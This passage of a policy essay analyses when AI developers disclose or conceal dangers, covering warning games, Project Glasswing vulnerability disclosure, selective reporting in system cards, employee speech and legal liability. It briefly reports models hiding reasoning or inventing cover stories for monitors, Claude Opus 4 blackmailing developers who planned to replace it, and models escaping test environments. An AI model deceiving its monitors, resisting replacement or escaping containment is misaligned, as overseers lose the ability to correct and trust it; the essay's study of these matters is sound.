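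A larger reward leads to more warnings, but it also makes B accelerate more often after each one. The table shows the result for different rewards. Without warnings, there would be 360 accidents per 10,000 projects.

| Outside reward | Total return, b | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings that trigger pursuit | Change in accidents per 10,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
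| 0 | 0.75 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −2.0 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −3.9 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −2.4 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +7.7 |

A modest reward of 1.725 prevents the most accidents. Above that, the harm from extra pursuit outweighs the benefit of extra warnings, and once the total return passes 4.95, the public would be safer with no warnings.

An official who judged the subsidy by reading the warnings might not notice the increase in pursuit, because every warning would still be true and the share from advanced laboratories would stay at 60% until B accelerated every time. With many rivals facing different costs of accelerating, that share would rise somewhat, but pursuit would still increase with the reward.

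Without an outside reward, a warning always reduces the risk of an accident in this model. A's only return from warning is then a lower chance of an accident, which would hurt A too. Since A also pays to prepare the warning and may lose part of its lead, it will warn only if it expects the precautions to prevent more accidents than B's acceleration causes, so its decision to warn is evidence that the warning helps.

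However, that guarantee fails if publicity or legal protection makes a warning profitable for other reasons, or if the warning protects A's own customers while B's hurry endangers people whose losses A can ignore. Unrewarded warnings are also rare. In the example, about 96% of laboratories with evidence say nothing.

When the return from reporting is 1 or less, the model also allows an outcome in which no laboratory ever warns, because B would treat any warning as proof that A is advanced and always accelerate. Ding considers this outcome unstable because less advanced laboratories have more to gain by breaking the silence, so B should doubt that a warning proves A is advanced. If this outcome did occur, the industry would look to outsiders like one with nothing to report.

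The results change if B has no hope of catching up. A safety warning then discourages B from investing because it reveals A's progress, which gives advanced laboratories a reason to warn more often. Ding's results therefore apply best to a close race. An industry leader that believed its lead was secure might be more open about dangers.

### A channel that rivals cannot see

Ding then adds a *confidential channel*, through which A can inform defenders without B noticing. The channel reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report reduces the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and A's return from the report is 3.75 instead of 4.

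When laboratories can report confidentially, competitor B pursues after only 8.33% of public warnings, down from 60.61%. An advanced laboratory loses 0.25 by reporting confidentially and would lose 3 if B pursued it. If B pursued after more than one in twelve public warnings (0.25/3), every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, which are not worth pursuing. If B pursued less often, every advanced laboratory would warn publicly, and B would want to pursue every time.

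Among advanced laboratories with evidence, the share that report it rises from 18% to 31%, and about a third of those that report now do so confidentially. Accidents prevented per 10,000 projects rise from 2.4 to 15.9.

The same figures allow a comparison of two simple legal duties. If every laboratory with evidence had to publish it, 70% of reports would come from advanced laboratories, B would accelerate after every one, and there would be 20 more accidents per 10,000 projects. If every laboratory had to tell defenders confidentially instead, and the reports reached as many of them as a public warning would, there would be 60 fewer accidents.

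The confidential channel works this well partly because Ding assumes it doesn't leak. The same few companies build AI, run most of the world's cloud computing and maintain much of its software, so the defenders a developer needs to warn may include its competitors.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could start repairs before other developers had similar models.

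Anthropic disclosed a good deal about what the model could do, including benchmark scores and descriptions of several flaws that maintainers had already repaired. One was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from a description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but if Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed.

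As in Ding's model, one announcement reached both defenders and competitors. But competitors could also read the benchmark scores, so if one of them sped up, it would be hard to tell whether the danger or the scores had prompted it. Google, which develops the competing Gemini models, was also one of the eleven partners in the defenders' channel.

A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives approved security specialists access to its models. The expansion does not show that OpenAI was racing to catch up with Anthropic, because the programme had been running since February and giving defenders more access differs from rushing to build a more dangerous model. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing", but this reveals little about OpenAI's plans. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement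 changed OpenAI's release schedule. A researcher would need to compare what OpenAI did with its earlier plans, which companies rarely publish.

Outside specialists disagreed about the secrecy. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the case for restricting access. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was glad that the project was finding flaws but denied that Mythos was better at finding them than other models. He also objected that Anthropic would not release details and expected people to trust it.

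Anthropic has since published running totals. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for flaws that its models had found in open-source software by November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
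| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired | 629 |

The rows do not form a strict sequence. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, and some of those may be false alarms.

Critics use a lower figure for repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repaired flaws, the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

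The apparent pace of repairs depends heavily on which count is used. The ledger's count rose by only 15 between early September and early November, which VulnCheck presents as a near standstill. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also recorded the dashboard's broader count, which was 421 in September. By that measure, maintainers repaired another 208 flaws over the same period.

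Neither count includes repairs that partners make to their own software. Outsiders usually can't see these repairs, but there are signs of them. In its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Most of the candidate flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software have not reached the people who could repair them, and commercial secrecy is not the obvious reason. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check the findings. By October, the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It also acknowledges on the dashboard that it has not yet reported many bugs that it or its partners have confirmed.

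The delay can make warnings redundant. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them about the problem. Skipping the checks, however, leaves that work to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen did not describe vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed only six, all of low severity.

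### When publishing the details would be dangerous

Developers can also argue that their silence protects the public from *information hazards*, which are harms that come from spreading true information. For example, anyone who reads a full description of an unfixed software flaw may be able to attack every machine that runs the software.

Security researchers handle this problem through coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainer about a flaw privately and publish it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The deadline keeps the maintainer from putting off the repair indefinitely. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work, each of which AI makes less likely: attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maintainer must repair it before someone else finds it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work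 out the flaw from it.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the standard period before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company says that if one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. In that case, secrecy leaves users uninformed while attackers can still find the flaw. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not yet published some serious flaws that were already past the old 90-day deadline, so even a developer with a written policy can stay silent for longer than it promised.

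Landolt and colleagues extend the argument from single flaws to whole AI models. In their game, a developer chooses when defenders and attackers get access to a new model. Defenders take longer because they must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only one working exploit.

Defenders do best if they get the model first. Releasing it to everyone at once gives both sides the same new ability and leaves the attackers' advantage in place, while withholding it from everyone leaves both sides where they were. The paper bases the players' abilities on estimates from a panel of language models, so its result supports giving defenders earlier access more strongly than it supports any particular length of head start. It also cites an encouraging case in which Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before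 the model's public release.

A developer that withholds information because attackers could use it has no reason to withhold it from people who could prevent the attack. Its safety explanation is therefore credible if it shares the information in confidence with defenders or officials. If it tells nobody, concern about rivals, reputation or lawsuits becomes a more likely explanation, although the developer may simply be short of staff, as the Glasswing backlog shows.

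A recent discovery in cryptography seems to pass this test. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not publish the details. They say they promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

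On December 2 the government urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that do not share the weaknesses of current systems. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A bank can follow this advice without knowing what is wrong with its current system.

Ding's model suggests that this warning may have been easier to give than most because both companies had made such discoveries, so neither would learn from the warning that it had fallen behind.

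The public still has to take a good deal on trust because outsiders cannot examine the findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, thinks the joint statement strongly suggests that no disaster is imminent. Outsiders can at least watch what the companies do. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) reports that both have moved up the change to their own systems from several years away to 2027. A company would be unlikely to take on that work for a weakness it considered trivial.

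The recipient of the confidential report also matters. A software maintainer will normally want to repair a flaw, whereas an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it for its own use. A report to a government may therefore formally satisfy the test but protect no one unless officials pass the warning on, as they did in December. The recipient also needs enough detail to act.

Secrecy about safety research is harder to justify. A developer may have good reason not to publish a method for getting around its safeguards, since attackers could use it, but that reason doesn't prevent it from showing the method to a government institute or to another developer whose models have the same weakness. If it shares the method with neither, the danger of publishing doesn't explain why.

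Outsiders usually can't see whether a developer has made a confidential report. Anthropic's ledger of hashes partly solves this problem. When the company publishes a flaw, anyone can confirm that the description matches the earlier entry. Other developers could do the same with the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. But the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, and a matching hash does not prove that the maintainer received the report. A ledger also can't reveal a finding that the developer never entered.

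## Reputation, selective reporting and employee speech

Customers, investors and officials like to hear that a model is safe. That gives a developer a reason to run easy tests and describe the results vaguely, even if it publishes every result. The people who make these choices may not think of them as concealment.

### Tests that understate what a model can do

The main public account of a model's dangers is usually its *system card*, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, compared such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the safety claims based on them, and found that most gave the claims little support.

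OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, and scored so high on the fourth that the test was becoming too easy to be informative. OpenAI still placed o3 below its high-risk threshold, without explaining why or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. A biosecurity official can't tell much about the risk from a score of 70% without knowing what score would be dangerous.

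Stein-Perlman also criticized the companies' *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, for instance by giving it suitable tools or several attempts. Three of Stein-Perlman's examples, which were chosen to illustrate the problem and are not a representative sample, show how much it can change a score:

| Test | First score | Score with different elicitation or scoring |
|---|---|---|
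| AI research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR, an independent evaluator) |
| One set of cyberattack tasks, a Meta model | 5% (Meta) | 100% (outside researchers) |
| AI research task, a Google DeepMind model | about 0.15 (one attempt) | about 0.72 (several attempts) |

Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The number of attempts matters because an attacker who can recognize a working answer will keep trying, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

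Concern for reputation is only one possible explanation for weak tests. Good elicitation takes skilled people and time, and both are scarce before a launch. Some readers of Stein-Perlman's analysis also defended high danger thresholds, arguing that models do better on tests than in real work. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, even though Meta's tests could not have shown that. But a developer has a strong commercial reason to fix a test that understates its model's coding skill, and much less reason to fix one that understates the model's ability to help with a weapon.

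A company's interpretation of a test can also change between reports. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, it listed the model as below that test's threshold and did not repeat the warning.

Concern for their reputations did not keep the companies quiet for long. A few months later, Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Their case that these models were safe therefore depended on safeguards that block harmful answers and keep thieves from copying the model.

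*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) tested four models on their knowledge of dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a weapon might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report that covered only knowledge would have made the two models look equally risky. Most of the companies whose reports the paper reviewed had published results from only one of the two kinds of test.

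### Late reports and the system cards of 2026

A report can also arrive too late to help. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published safety results, although it had promised the Biden White House it would publish reports on significant new models. As Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out, the promise arguably did not require a report on the day of release, and Google had labelled the model experimental. But people were already using it, and outsiders could not tell whether Google had found a danger, found none, or not looked. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

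System cards from 2026 still have some of these weaknesses. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, judged that the card overstated how far outsiders could verify its claims and understated how serious some declines in safety were. They found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google, though Anthropic gave more information on how its models compared with competitors' and on whether test questions had leaked into training data.

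The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more favourable to Anthropic's testing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited the company with strong elicitation in some evaluations, an area Stein-Perlman had faulted a year earlier. It also found that the large US developers had published fuller safety frameworks, which state the dangers a company will test for and how it will respond, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

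A longer safety document does not necessarily contain more evidence. For *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) read eight release documents and frameworks from four developers and observed that the evidence most important to a release decision may stay inside the company. An outsider can then check whether the published argument is coherent, but not whether the company left out a result that would have undermined it.

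### Picking the best of many results

Leaving out results can mislead even if every published result is accurate. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. Companies could then choose which scores to make public.

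Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. The highest score would, on average, be about two standard deviations above the true level. If the standard deviation were 10 points, a developer that published only the highest score would gain about 20 points without improving anything.

Meta's variants presumably differed from one another, and there is nothing wrong with trying many prototypes and releasing the best. The Arena's operators also disputed parts of the analysis and said that private testing was open to all developers. But readers need to know how many attempts preceded a published score and which model earned it. Meta advertised a high Arena ranking for a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download.

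Arena votes measure what users like and are little use for judging danger, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests when a developer reports only the lowest score. A company that measured a model's skill at cyberattacks in 27 slightly different ways and published only the most reassuring result would understate the risk by about two standard deviations.

### The antidepressant trials

Nobody has measured how much selective reporting distorts the public record on AI, because outsiders have no complete list of the tests that developers ran. Such a list exists for some drugs, because US companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials they intend to use in an application for approval, and later submit the results.

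In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA files to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

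A doctor who relied on the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The published benefit was also about a third larger, with an average advantage over a placebo of 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

Each of the drugs still did better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so the literature misled doctors only about how well the drugs worked. The study could not determine whether companies had failed to submit bad results or journals had rejected them. AI developers publish their own system cards, so journal rejection cannot explain what those cards omit.

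Trial registration has since become much more public. Leading medical journals announced that from 2005 they would publish only trials that researchers had registered before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law requires many sponsors to post their results. Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 with four newer antidepressants. They found that journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, compared with 3 of 36 in the first study, and had exaggerated the drugs' benefit about half as much.

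A 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a larger change among major heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers began registering such trials publicly. Other things changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Sponsors also often miss the deadlines that US law sets for posting results. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials that were due.

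The 11 trials that journals presented as positive matter as much for AI as the 22 that never appeared. The articles on those 11 seem to have departed from the companies' planned methods. A public register that listed only the dates and subjects of AI evaluations would expose missing reports, but it would not show whether a developer had changed its standard afterwards. To prevent such changes, developers would have to record in advance how they will elicit a model's abilities and what score they will treat as dangerous. Testers could still report abilities they found by chance, as long as they labelled them as unplanned.

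### What employees can say

Employees can correct a misleading report because they know what the company left out. But they depend on the company for their pay and, at a frontier developer, often for shares worth much more.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and stood to lose $2 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI then released most former employees from the terms.

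The secrecy of the agreement did separate harm. Several senior safety staff had just left, and outsiders could not tell whether those who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them. This is Dye's problem applied to people instead of firms. Once the agreement became public, outsiders at least had less reason to find silence reassuring.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details. The lack of detail could mean that the agreements worked or that the signatories had little to report.

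Employers can also control what current staff publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of advanced AI at OpenAI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team there, also cited tighter limits on his publications when he resigned that October. Both accounts come from people who chose to leave, and those who stayed may have seen things differently.

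The formal rules are now more generous. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation and lets staff use a 24-hour anonymous hotline. The policy also recognizes their right to report to government agencies. The company's summary names four: California's attorney general and the federal agencies for labour relations, employment discrimination and securities. None of these specializes in AI safety, though the list is not exhaustive.

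The policy still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. Companies need such a rule, but employees may find it hard to apply. An engineer who wants to warn another developer about a flaw in a widely used training method would have to describe the method. The law might not protect that warning, because it would go to a developer rather than a government agency, so the cautious choice is to say nothing.

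### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of that summer's attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company also denied that the firings were "about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

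The three disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

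Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing the investigation. OpenAI may be right to keep personnel matters private. It also has a reasonable interest in strict rules, because a company is more likely to show auditors sensitive material if it trusts the staff who work with those auditors. If the three employees did break the rules, keeping them on staff might have made OpenAI more wary of outside auditors.

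But the dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true. Someone who works with an auditor and doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which messages are safe to send, and the simplest precaution is to send fewer. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling its staff what kind of communication it had punished, without publishing anyone's emails. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the company's earlier firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov.

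### Fears about models that nobody outside can test

Some staff talk to journalists anonymously instead. On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

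Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

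Worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so two dozen sources cannot show how common the fear is among thousands of employees. Outsiders learn from the article that the companies hold worrying evidence, which makes it harder for the companies to imply by their silence that they have nothing to report. But the article does not include enough detail for another developer to look for the same behaviour in its own models.

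Staff at the companies are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This might protect the public from misuse, but almost no one except employees would be able to notice faults, so their freedom to speak would matter more.

### Candour and exaggeration

Reputation can also encourage disclosure. A developer that admits its model's faults may seem more trustworthy when it says that another model is safe, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with industry-leading transparency. But disclosure can bring bad publicity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 briefly described tests in which the model tried to blackmail developers who planned to replace it. News outlets soon reported the finding widely. A company that had not run such a test, or had not published the result, would have avoided that coverage.

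Critics also accuse developers of exaggerating risks rather than concealing them. Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) thinks this suspicion is clearly wrong. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He also points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed, and that some employees gave up valuable equity to warn the public.

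This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that any particular claim is accurate, because someone who sincerely fears AI can still overstate what the latest model did, especially if doing so attracts customers. Altman has since praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry.

Exaggeration harms decentralized discovery because people who hear too many false alarms stop responding to true ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a danger that a hospital could guard against. The precaution costs $40,000 and prevents a loss of $100,000 if the danger is real, so it is worthwhile only if a warning has at least a 40% chance of being true. The hospital knows how often warnings are true but can't tell which are true.

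| What developers do | True warnings | False warnings | Share that are true | Does the hospital act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every danger and nothing else | 100 | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| Report every danger and exaggerate 10% of harmless cases | 100 | 90 | 53% | Yes |
| Report every danger and exaggerate 30% of harmless cases | 100 | 270 | 27% | No |
| Hide half the dangers and exaggerate 10% of harmless cases | 50 | 90 | 36% | No |

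The last row shows how concealment and exaggeration can reinforce each other. The hospital would tolerate the same 90 false alarms if developers reported every real danger. When developers hide half of the real dangers, the hospital ignores warnings about the other half too, including those from honest developers. Brundage said he left OpenAI partly because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype.

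A developer can partly escape this problem by giving evidence that others can check. Software maintainers, for example, can reproduce a reported flaw and fix it, whatever they think of the developer's motives. But outsiders cannot check a claim that an unreleased model is too hard to control unless the developer lets someone else examine it.

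## Legal exposure and the advantage of not knowing

A company that finds a danger in its product may have to explain to a court what it knew and when. This gives AI developers a reason to conceal the dangers they find, and sometimes a reason not to look for them.

### How a finding becomes evidence

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before the trial. Lawyers call this process discovery, which is unrelated to decentralized discovery. Emails, test logs and draft reports can all be relevant, so if an engineer sends her manager a written warning that a model could help people break into hospitals, a jury may later read it.

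Many claims over accidents depend on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer could remove a hazard from its model for $30 million, and that the hazard, if present, has a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm. For a developer that knows from testing that the hazard exists, the expected harm is $50 million, so it is negligent if it doesn't pay for the fix. For a developer that hasn't tested and thinks there is a 10% chance that the hazard exists, the expected harm is only $5 million, so it has no duty to pay for the fix. The two models could cause identical accidents, but the test result makes it much easier to win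 a case against the first developer.

Knowing about a risk can also increase the penalty. A company that consciously ignores a serious risk may be reckless as well as careless, and in many US states a jury can then award punitive damages on top of compensation.

Ignorance is not a complete defence, because courts also ask what a careful company should have known. A company also cannot always excuse itself by showing that its competitors do the same thing. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a 1932 case over a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. The court found the lack of a receiver careless, although most tugboats had none. By the same reasoning, a developer could be at fault for skipping a cheap safety test that nobody else in the industry runs. But the victim's lawyers would have to work out which test was missing and show what it would have found.

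### The November 2026 lawsuit

Plaintiffs can use public warnings too. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They also say that the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work.

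Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint cites comments by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX about AI's potential to destroy civilization. The complaint also describes incidents in which models escaped testing environments and attacked government websites.

The case is at an early stage, so nobody knows how much weight a court will give these comments. A chief executive's remark about civilization is weak evidence that any particular model is defective, but it could make it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. A bad test result for a specific model would be more useful to a plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might worry more about system cards, which report such results, than about speeches.

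A company might have been named in this lawsuit even if it had warned less. The two news reports mention warnings from the leaders of Anthropic and SpaceX, but the nonprofits also sued Google and Meta.

Public reassurances also carry legal risks. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT. A developer's warnings and assurances may therefore both be used against it in court. It can reduce both risks by publishing statements too general to prove anything, like the brief mentions of "security" in companies' annual filings.

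### What legal privilege protects

*Legal privilege* lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. US law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and gives some protection to material that lawyers and the people working for them prepare for an expected lawsuit. These protections are useful because a developer that can speak frankly to its lawyers is more likely to ask whether it has to report an incident, and to get the right answer.

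The US Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege does not protect the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary test report also doesn't make the report privileged. If an engineer saw a model disable its own monitoring, plaintiffs can ask her what she saw, even if they can't read what she told the company's lawyer about it. But they have to know enough to ask the right question.

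A company can lose legal protection for a document by sharing it too widely. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for ordinary business reasons. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. Other companies could conclude that they should show such reports to fewer people.

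The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than 60 people involved in cybersecurity, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for an article published in 2023. They found that after a cyberattack on a company, lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, in case plaintiffs obtained it. This made it harder for companies to learn from the attacks.

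The same could happen inside a frontier developer. If lawyers direct an incident investigation, the full account may reach only a few engineers and executives. The team training the next model might get an instruction to change a setting but no explanation of what went wrong, and other developers would get no information about the incident.

### Strategic ignorance

*Strategic ignorance* means choosing not to test or investigate something because knowing the answer would be damaging. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that US courts were rewarding it.

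To win in court, someone who develops cancer after exposure to a chemical normally has to present scientific research linking the chemical to the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do this research. If it does none, the government and the victims probably won't either, and the claim fails. If the manufacturer does the research and finds a risk, it has produced evidence for the plaintiffs. Finding no risk benefits the manufacturer little, because customers tend to assume products are safe and courts do not reliably protect a company that has tested its product well.

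Wagner distinguishes ignorance that a manufacturer could have remedied from the limits of science. For example, an experiment to show with 95% confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals could require six million rodents, more than any company could reasonably test. But an ordinary cancer study cost $2–4 million in the 1990s, and a manufacturer that hadn't run one could have. Wagner objects that courts made victims bear the consequences of both kinds of uncertainty.

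More than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research at all. Wagner also cites a comparison by the US National Research Council of how many products had enough data for at least a partial assessment of their health hazards:

| Type of product | Share with enough data |
|---|---|
| Food additives | 95% |
| Pesticides | 94% |
| Drugs | 92% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 62% |
| Largely unregulated chemicals | about 10% |

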